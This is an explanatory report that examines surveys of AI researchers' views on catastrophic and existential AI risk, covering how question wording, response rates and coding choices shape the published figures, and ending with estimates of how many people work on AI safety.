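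The panel's threshold for catastrophe is the death of a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. That is lower than the threshold in the AI Impacts survey in one respect, because it falls far short of extinction. It is higher in another, because machines taking permanent control of the world without killing anyone would count as a catastrophe in the survey but not for the panel. Neither set of figures can therefore serve as an upper or lower limit for the other.

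The probabilities are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%. But in 2022, a similar group of superforecasters gave only a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, well below the experts' estimate at the time.

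*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a study of 272 experts that also set a fairly low threshold for catastrophe. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible civilisation-scale harm such as the collapse of privacy. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of such an outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Out of context, "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" could refer to this study, to the panel's rapid world or to the median on the loss-of-control question, and so to events ranging from a very expensive accident to human extinction.

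### Why a probability is not a priority

The right amount of safety research depends on how much of the risk it would remove as well as on how large the risk is, so a high P(doom) doesn't by itself mean that a researcher should want a great deal of it, or a low one very little.

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2% and believes that moving a third of all AI research to safety would halve it. With more than eight billion people alive, that one-point reduction is equivalent to saving over 80 million lives on average, so she may well support the move. Her colleague puts the chance at 20%, ten times her estimate, but is convinced that nobody can do useful work on the problem until the dangerous systems exist. He expects extra research today to remove none of the risk, so he sees no reason to support it.

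The AI Impacts answers show that some respondents want more priority for safety research even though they give catastrophe a low probability. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, but only 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. Even if everyone in that 38% wanted more priority for safety research, about 32% of respondents must have wanted it while giving such an outcome less than a 10% chance. At least 12% must have wanted it while giving such an outcome less than a 5% chance.

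The safety leaders at the 2026 summit had a median estimate of 25% for extinction or disempowerment. Yet when they were asked whether the community that works on existential risk should give more or fewer resources to various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), their average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, slightly in favour of less. By contrast, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for work against people who might use AI to seize power. Only 15% chose technical safety research when they could pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Many probably felt that their own community already spent a lot on misalignment and neglected other things. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

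P(doom) also normally takes account of the safety work a person expects. A researcher may say 2% because she assumes that companies will spend heavily on safety and solve the main problems in time. If they cut that spending because experts put the risk at only 2%, her estimate would rise. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, as expecting humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Someone could fully agree with him and still have a low P(doom) if she was confident that better alignment would arrive first. For decisions about research, it would be more useful to know both the risk with the extra work and the risk without it. None of these surveys collected both estimates.

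People also differ in how much risk they will accept for a given benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for the faster economic growth that advanced AI might bring. Two researchers who both put the probability of doom at 5% can disagree about whether that is tolerable, because one gives more weight to the diseases that AI might cure and the other to the generations that would never be born.

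People also mean different things by the same number. Axios points out that inside an AI company, "10%" can mean enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. An engineer who calculated 10% from known failures would want to fix them, while a researcher who says 10% because she has no idea may first want studies to find out whether the true figure is closer to 0.1% or to 50%.

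## Asking openly what worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues wanted AI researchers to name the danger themselves, rather than estimate the probability of one already chosen for them, such as extinction. In the UCL survey they asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people in their analysis, 3,718 wrote a response.

### From written answers to percentages

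The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51, including categories for answers that did not address the question or fit no other category, and assigned each answer to up to three. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so most answers probably went into only one category.

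The most common worries were:

- malicious use, meaning deliberate harm by criminals or others: 10.6%
- misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use: 9.9%
- misinformation: 8.8%
- the effect on jobs: 7.1%

Existential risk came sixteenth, named by 3.4% of respondents, or about 126 people. It ranked below hype (5.1%), bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%). Another 1.4% said that nothing about AI worried them.

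Karanam, the primary coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The two largest, "misuse" and malicious use, were hard to tell apart. One answer in the "misuse" category calls AI a powerful tool that people can misuse "in the wrong hands", which could just as well describe malicious use. Karanam adds that few of the people who worried about misuse described a particular case, so it was often unclear whose intentions they feared. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often two coders working independently would have chosen the same category.

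The ranking also depends on how finely the coders divided each subject. Answers from people who distrust the large technology companies could fall under "power concentration" (3.9%), "profit-driven" (3.2%) or "tech companies" (2.1%). A single category for all three would have included up to 9.2% of answers and might have ranked third. The coders kept malicious use as one category, although a respondent in it was worried about criminals, armies and greedy corporations.

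### Between 3% and 12%

Several other categories border on existential risk. If they count too, the share grows:

| Category added | Share of answers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% | 11.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 12.0% |

The 12% is an upper limit for these five categories, because it counts an answer twice if the coders put it into two of them. The overlap is probably small. Four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that together they cover nearly 25% of answers. With a similar overlap, the five categories in the table would cover about 11%. Random sampling error could move the 3.4% by only about 0.6 points either way.

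Not everyone in the wider group was thinking of a catastrophe. The sample answer for "alignment and control" is about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not serve people's interests, which could refer to a bank that uses a faulty system to approve loans. The sample answer for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which hardly expresses a fear. The share of respondents who were most worried about losing control of AI in a way that threatens humanity is therefore probably well below 12%, though it may be above 3.4%.

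The share of researchers who worry most about a catastrophe of any kind, however, could be higher than even 12%, because the categories describe how harm would come about and most don't indicate how bad the respondent thought it could get. A researcher whose greatest fear is that terrorists will use AI to engineer a pandemic belongs under malicious use, and one who most fears that competition over AI will lead to a world war belongs under "geopolitics" (0.2%).

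Karanam also warns that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and industry. Karanam takes this as a sign that the idea has spread beyond a small circle in Silicon Valley, even though few researchers call it their top worry.

These answers date from June and July 2024, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part. As Tech Brew points out, the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, about a fifth of respondents chose misaligned AI as the greatest risk. That may reflect a change of mind since 2024, but the poll was small, and respondents had to choose from a short list that left out answers they might have written in a blank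 space, such as "jobs" or "hype".

### Do researchers see AI as a normal technology?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They mean that researchers worry mainly about harm from how people deploy AI rather than about a potential superintelligence.

Other answers in the survey fit this reading. Respondents' top three choices from a list of possible negative effects were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had chosen the same three in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. The two groups differed much more over benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. According to Tech Brew, 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than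 risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that forecasting surveys impose their own framing. A researcher asked to estimate the probability of human extinction cannot reply that extinction is the wrong thing to ask about. Some respondents to the AI Impacts survey had the same complaint. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part. He thought the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" and that such talk distracted from more urgent problems.

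Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. It also argues that many people once assumed nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and that only a direct question could show whether that was true.

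The objection is a good reason to add an open question, but the answers don't establish that researchers see AI as normal. Among the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to worry about existential risk and alignment. One respondent who worried about jobs thought AI might replace white-collar work entirely, which no earlier technology has done. A researcher can expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful and still worry most about who will control it or who will lose their livelihood.

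Nearly a quarter of the written answers were about how people use AI, but researchers do not put all the responsibility on users. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Most thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities, and only one in four would let AI companies train their models on any publicly available text or images. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that researchers do not see the technology as morally neutral.

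### One greatest worry is not a full list

A hospital doctor may worry most about the shortage of nurses, perhaps because it is certain and she sees it every day, and still think her hospital should prepare for a pandemic. Similarly, Petra, the invented image-recognition researcher, worries most about faked video but puts the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe at 10%.

The 3% figure therefore cannot show how many researchers are concerned about existential risk. Karanam's answer to the question in the article's title, "Our survey suggests not", goes further than the evidence allows. Finding out what else researchers take seriously requires a survey that lets them rate several dangers separately.

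Grace and colleagues did this in 2023, when they gave 1,345 respondents a list of 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The choices were no concern, a little, substantial and extreme. The scenarios that most often received "substantial" or "extreme" were:

- AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale (79%)
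- AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73%)
- AI worsens economic inequality (71%)

Every scenario on the list received one of those two ratings from more than 30% of respondents. Two of the 11 were about systems with the wrong goals. In one, such a system causes a catastrophe, and in the other, such systems become very powerful and reduce humans' role in making decisions. When Grace and colleagues ordered the list by the share of "extreme" ratings, these two scenarios came seventh and tenth.

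In both surveys, misinformation ranks near the top of researchers' worries and loss of control ranks further down. But the surveys differ greatly in how many people appear to be worried. Only 3.4% of the UCL respondents named existential risk, and at most 12% named anything close to it, while at least 30% of respondents in the other survey thought each of the wrong-goals scenarios deserved substantial concern. Much of that gap probably arises because the UCL survey asked people what worried them most, while the other asked them to rate each danger.

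The 30% has its own weakness, because respondents could rate all 11 scenarios as extreme without having to choose between them. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely or because they thought it would be disastrous. The fixed AI Impacts list also left out two of the more common worries in the UCL survey, poor public understanding of AI (5.4%) and hype (5.1%).

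Many researchers also seem to take engineered viruses seriously, judging by the 73% for dangerous groups. The UCL coders would probably have put this worry under malicious use.

### What specialists in AI risk rank highest

The 2026 study of 272 experts by Noetel and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. After each round, the organisers show everyone an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and let them revise their own. Participants can learn from one another without deferring to the most famous or loudest members. This panel went through three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 members completed all of them.

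For each of 24 risks, participants estimated how much harm it would do by 2030. They divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, a level that starts far short of extinction). These five risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments took no new measures against them:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
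| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth, so their order means little. The panel saw larger differences in their chances of catastrophic harm. It rated false information almost as high as weapons on average severity, but much less likely to end in catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" includes a system's ability to deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or the system's own goals. It therefore overlaps with both the malicious use and existential risk categories from UCL.

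When the panel assumed that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe from AI with misaligned goals fell by eight points to 9%. The chance from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, the same as for environmental harm. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Noetel and the team warn against combining the figures to conclude that at least one catastrophe is nearly certain, because the risks are linked and the panel never estimated the combined chance.

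In a separate question, every participant chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyber attacks were chosen by 26.8%, concentration of power by 23.5%, and large-scale disinformation and influence by 22.1%. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most common worry was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been at random. The UCL answers were similarly scattered, although those respondents could name only one worry and had no list to choose from.

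Overreliance on AI came eighth among the panel's concerns but twentieth in severity, which suggests that people's main worries can differ from the risks they expect to do the most damage. The comparison is imperfect because everyone chose their top concerns from the full list, but participants rated severity only for risks they knew well. As few as 34 people rated some risks, and specialists may overestimate the danger they study.

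This panel also differs greatly from the researchers in the other two surveys. According to MIT, its members came from universities, government AI safety institutes, national governments and financial companies. They needed experience or publications in AI risk or governance to qualify, and some had put themselves forward. Only nine reported working at a frontier AI company. Noetel and the team accept that such people may be more worried than experts in general. The panel's answers are better evidence of how risk specialists compare dangers than of what a typical machine-learning researcher believes.

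### Large risks and large benefits together

Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) looked for common combinations of opinion rather than the greatest worry. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method called latent profile analysis to group those with similar patterns of answers. According to the summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of scientists (40.9%) was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21.2% of the public fell into that group.

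Another 20.6% of scientists were positive about AI and 9.5% were sceptical, compared with 4.4% and 25.3% of the public. Bao and colleagues classed most of the rest as "ambiguous". Only 0.2% of scientists were indifferent.

These profiles make the UCL question about the balance of risks and benefits harder to interpret. A researcher who expects AI to cure many diseases and also sees a serious chance of disaster may say the benefits are greater. A colleague who expects modest benefits and almost no harm may give the same answer. The 87% who thought the benefits at least matched the risks could include many of both.

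An earlier study of scientists in the United States found a similar pattern. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) reported that AI scientists saw about as much risk as the public did, but greater benefits. The 2025 profiles may come from the same survey, in which case they describe opinion before ChatGPT.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the public in a 2025 report. O'Donovan and colleagues write that the experts were more optimistic about AI, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

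## Who answers, and how wording changes the answer

Most of the researchers invited to take these surveys did not reply, so every percentage describes only those who did. If the two groups think differently, the results suffer from non-response bias. Seemingly trivial changes to a question's wording or format may also change how people answer, which psychologists call a framing effect.

### Response rates on one basis

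The two main surveys calculated their published response rates differently. Grace and colleagues got 15% by dividing the 2,778 people who answered at least one question by the 18,459 email addresses that worked. O'Donovan and colleagues got 7.6% by dividing the 7,595 people who started the UCL survey by all 99,516 people they had invited. Only 5,318 of those who started finished. The analysis covers 4,260, because the team dropped anyone who had not clicked "yes" on the consent form.

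Dividing by every address the teams wrote to, working or not, gives a fairer comparison:

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted as respondents | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

On any of these measures, AI Impacts reached two to three times as large a share of its list as O'Donovan and colleagues did. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how many of their emails failed to arrive. If 8% did, as in the AI Impacts survey, the last figure would rise from 4.3% to 4.7%. The failure rate may have been higher, since some of the UCL addresses came from papers more than four years old.

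Neither rate is unusual. Bao and colleagues got 8% in their survey of AI scientists, and the 2022 survey of language-processing researchers got about 5%. Zhang and colleagues got 20% in 2019 from a much shorter list. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, 15% is respectable for a survey of this size, but the answers to this and other surveys with low response rates may still not be representative.

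The UCL survey has more respondents, which reduces random error but not non-response bias. If worried researchers are twice as likely to reply as calm ones, inviting ten times as many people will produce the same skewed percentage with a smaller margin of error.

### What the missing answers could change

Suppose AI Impacts had contacted exactly 1,000 researchers and 15% had replied. If 70% of those 150 wanted more priority for safety research, as in 2023, that would be 105 people. Because the views of the other 850 are unknown, support among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 10.5%, if none of the 850 agreed, to 95.5%, if all of them did.

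Those limits are the narrowest possible without assuming anything about the people who didn't reply, and they are too wide to be useful. It is more practical to work out how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn the result. A majority of the 1,000 is just over 500 people, and 105 have already said yes, so the majority disappears only if fewer than 395 of the 850 non-respondents agree. That is about 46%, some 24 points lower than support among respondents.

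If the 1,000 researchers were evenly split, the survey would show 70% support only if 21% of those in favour and 9% of the rest had replied.

Non-response could more easily change the median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. About 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, so the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same. Even then, many researchers would consider the risk serious.

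The limits are even wider for the UCL survey. Existential risk was the main worry of 126 respondents, or 3.4%, but the full list had 99,516 people, so the true share on that list could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. Neither extreme is believable, but for the share to reach even 10%, non-respondents would have to name existential risk about three times as often as respondents did.

### Checks for bias

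Grace and colleagues tried to attract people who had no particular interest in the subject. In a pilot, they offered $50 to 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone $50, including the group first offered nothing. They also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 was a good reason to take part even for people uninterested in the future of AI.

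The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. It linked to earlier rounds and named some of the team, so a curious or well-informed recipient could have guessed that the survey covered risk. In 2022, Katja Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about extinction. According to AI Impacts, each combination of logos had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. Grace changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and doesn't call it a careful experiment, but a logo that strongly attracted people would probably have raised the response rate noticeably.

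The team then looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and industry researchers were 61% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Most of these gaps probably had little effect on the results. Women made up only around a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents. If they were 10% of respondents and 15% of non-respondents, and their support for safety research differed from men's by as much as 20 points, correcting the imbalance would move the total by about one point. Highly cited authors and industry researchers rated the chance of catastrophe about the same as everyone else did. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave higher probabilities, so including more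 of them would probably have raised the overall estimate.

This comparison covers public facts about researchers, such as their jobs and citation counts, but non-response bias depends on their opinions of safety research, which usually aren't public. The industry gap shows that willingness to reply can differ greatly between groups. For non-response bias to have created the 70% majority, people who don't want more safety research would have to be about 56% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. That is only slightly more extreme than the 61% for industry. Such a gap would be more surprising for an opinion that the invitation never mentioned, but it is possible.

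Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and 7.6% said the same about when such machines might arrive. Nearly everyone who works on existential risk would be in the first group, so they can make up no more than about a tenth of the sample. Even if that whole tenth wanted more safety research, about 67% of the other respondents would still want it.

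AI Impacts adds that the 5% median for extinction holds even among respondents who had thought little about the subject. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, so their answers are good evidence that respondents with a strong interest in the subject did not create the median, though such respondents may have raised the mean.

It is weaker evidence about people who stayed away because they dislike the subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to take part because many of them took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them opposed giving safety more priority, counting them would lower the 70% to just under 60%.

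Others may have refused the survey without opening it. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve out of tens of thousands did, and two of them wrote that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace mentions a rough guess that 10% of refusals might be due to people's opinions, but thinks even that is unlikely. If the guess were right, all those people opposed giving safety more priority, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, overall support for more priority would be 64%.

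Few people who started the survey quit before finishing it. Grace considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% of respondents quit and the next least worried 5% skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay participants and sent two reminders. They report no comparison with non-respondents, and they assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer. The effect on the results is hard to predict, because the survey might have attracted both researchers who fear extinction and researchers who are annoyed by talk of it and wanted to write about hype. The survey was available only in English, although respondents worked in 92 countries.

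### An audience that chose itself

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who chaired the discussion, report the audience's opinions in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Eighty-nine people answered the questions both before and after the talk. Their mean answer on extinction beforehand was 50.5%, about three times the AI Impacts mean.

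The 89 respondents were about half of those present, a far higher response rate than in either survey of researchers. But everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so the high response rate does little to make the sample representative.

Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Self-selection probably explains most of the difference, although only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

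The probability question differed from the one Grace and colleagues used. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out some of the ways a catastrophe might be prevented. They also replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", five of which lay above 20%. Someone with no firm opinion might choose the middle range, 40–60%, because it looks moderate, but the median AI researcher's answer of 5% lies on the border between the two lowest ranges.

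### Percentages and odds

Format had a much larger effect in work connected with a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity between June and October of that year. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

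In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample some examples of probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first figure is 750,000 times lower than 5%.

The institute introduced the odds format and the examples together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People tend to stay close to numbers they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. A percentage brings to mind whole numbers from 1 to 99, while the examples brought to mind events as rare as a given newborn becoming president of the United States. Neither answer is obviously a respondent's true opinion. Someone who moves from 5% to 1 in 15 million probably had no settled probability, only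 a feeling that extinction was possible but unlikely.

AI researchers work with numbers and may be less easily swayed. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, and answers elsewhere in their survey did depend on format. When they asked respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the combined answer was 17 years. When they instead asked for the probability of HLMI by particular years, the answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

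Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a larger effect. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks by 2047, but the same chance for all occupations only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. Grace and colleagues offer some possible reasons for the 69-year gap. For example, people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

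Grace argues against reading the 5% for extinction as an inflated version of a tiny probability. Somebody who believes in 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number, she says, would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly stand for a tiny probability, and that those who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers. To her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect of six orders of magnitude only once.

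The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates could also have entered 0 or 1, yet their median was 5% before they saw the odds format. The AI Impacts survey's four questions on extreme outcomes had medians of 5% or 10%, which shows that the result holds across different wordings. But respondents answered all four in percentages, so the agreement doesn't show whether the result would hold in another format. The size of the format's effect on AI researchers will remain unknown until somebody gives them the "1 in X" version.

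The question on safety research is safe from this particular problem, since respondents never had to produce a number.

### Predicting the panel instead of the future

Sometimes the wording goes wrong between the questionnaire and the report. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the first results of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which later produced the 2026 risk estimates. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress.

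The institute had asked respondents to read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predict what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. It had not asked how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared reading these percentages as probabilities to confusing a candidate's expected share of the vote with the chance of winning. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be nearly certain that the candidate will win.

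A forum writer who uses the name titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. To adapt the example slightly, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her average forecast of the panel's vote is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

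Her best answer to the institute's question is therefore 36%, although she puts the probability of rapid progress at 23%. That answer is best because the institute penalised forecasts by the square of their error, which rewards giving the average. If it had penalised the size of the error itself, her best answer would have been 20%, the vote she considers most likely.

Hardly anyone does such sums in the middle of a long questionnaire, and the description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the institute's original description would have been accurate for them, but only by luck.

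By 2 December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose "rapid". The correction can't establish what respondents meant. Combining the panel's separate risk estimates for slow and rapid worlds into a single figure requires a probability for each world, which the 23% does not provide.

The institute asked about the panel's vote because experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. Its researchers told titotal that the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, which each rest on several pieces of evidence. The critic accepted that the mistake did not invalidate the rest of the report, but recommended asking for the plain probability first and the prediction about the panel second.

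Bouchard also objected that the scenarios had no option below "slow", which already included household robots that can load a dishwasher. An expert who expected less than that had to choose "slow" as the nearest match, and the list might have persuaded some people that rapid change was normal. One of the report's authors replied that other panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived, so people evidently interpreted the same three pages quite differently.

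### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

The researchers who criticised the AI Impacts survey in Scientific American in early 2024 were worried about more than response rates. Grace answered many of the common criticisms in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025.

Some of the suspicion was about money, because AI Impacts has received funds from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of that movement who have also supported campaigns about existential risk. Grace replies that this kind of work attracts funding easily, so her team gains little by pleasing anyone. Much of the money went to respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to put it back. She had earlier told Scientific American that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think, and that she had written a detailed argument against the view that AI will drive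 humanity extinct.

The team also registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers, so a sceptic can recalculate the results. These steps are good safeguards against doctored numbers, but they don't affect which questions get asked. People who consider extinction important will ask about it whether or not a funder encourages them.

Dietterich objected that some questions required respondents to assume that HLMI would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. His objection is fair for the question on HLMI's long-run effects, but the direct questions on extinction contained no such assumption, and their medians were at least as high.

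Tim van Erven complained that the scenarios did not specify how or when extinction would happen, or what the AI could do. The loss-of-control version of the question did specify a mechanism, but he seems to be right about the rest. Two respondents who both answered 5% may have been thinking of AIs with different capabilities and of different time periods.

Grace also concedes that the direct questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the survey can't show how respondents divided their probability between the two. She suspects that the share for literal extinction may be low, because some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. Headlines in January 2024 that gave a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the answers supported, since a 5% answer could also have come from a researcher who expects people to survive but have no say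 in their future.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the invitation list for leaving out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI ethics. Including researchers who publish there would probably have increased concern about discrimination and surveillance, and might have lowered the average probability of extinction, but the effect would depend on how many were added. Mitchell had ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer requests for work from strangers, and she suspected that the survey attracted junior people who receive less email. The lower response rate among highly cited researchers supports her suspicion, but those who did respond gave similar answers to the rest, which suggests that the imbalance made little difference to the results.

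Dietterich's broader complaint was that respondents were guessing. He thought few of them had done a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. He would rather fund research into each risk and benefit. Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough and says they are often a better reason for further study than for acting on the exact figures. But she argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology assumes something about its benefits and harms. Without a trustworthy model, she prefers the guesses of many informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

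Grace lists non-response bias among the survey's remaining weaknesses and suggests measuring it by paying some researchers much more than the usual $50. This would bring in people unwilling to take part at the usual rate. If their answers matched those of other respondents, the 85% who did not respond in 2023 would be much less of a concern.

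## Counting the people who work on safety

Counts of the people who work on safety rely heavily on guesswork, because employers rarely publish the number and whoever is counting has to decide which jobs are safety jobs. But these counts don't require a questionnaire, so nobody can skew them by declining to reply.

### McAleese's count, step by step

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025. About 600 did technical work, such as studying how models reach their answers or testing them for dangerous abilities. The other 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 estimate was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents.

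McAleese listed every safety organisation he could find, using web searches and an AI research tool. He looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at the number of people working on safety, and added up the results. If only some of the staff worked on safety, he guessed the fraction, so a think tank whose 20 employees spent half their time on safety would count as 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs).

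The technical list came to 629 full-time equivalents, or 604 without three organisations that had closed. Only 90 of the 604 were at large AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. University groups had roughly 130, and the British government's AI Security Institute had another 50. Most of the rest were at small non-profits and start-ups.

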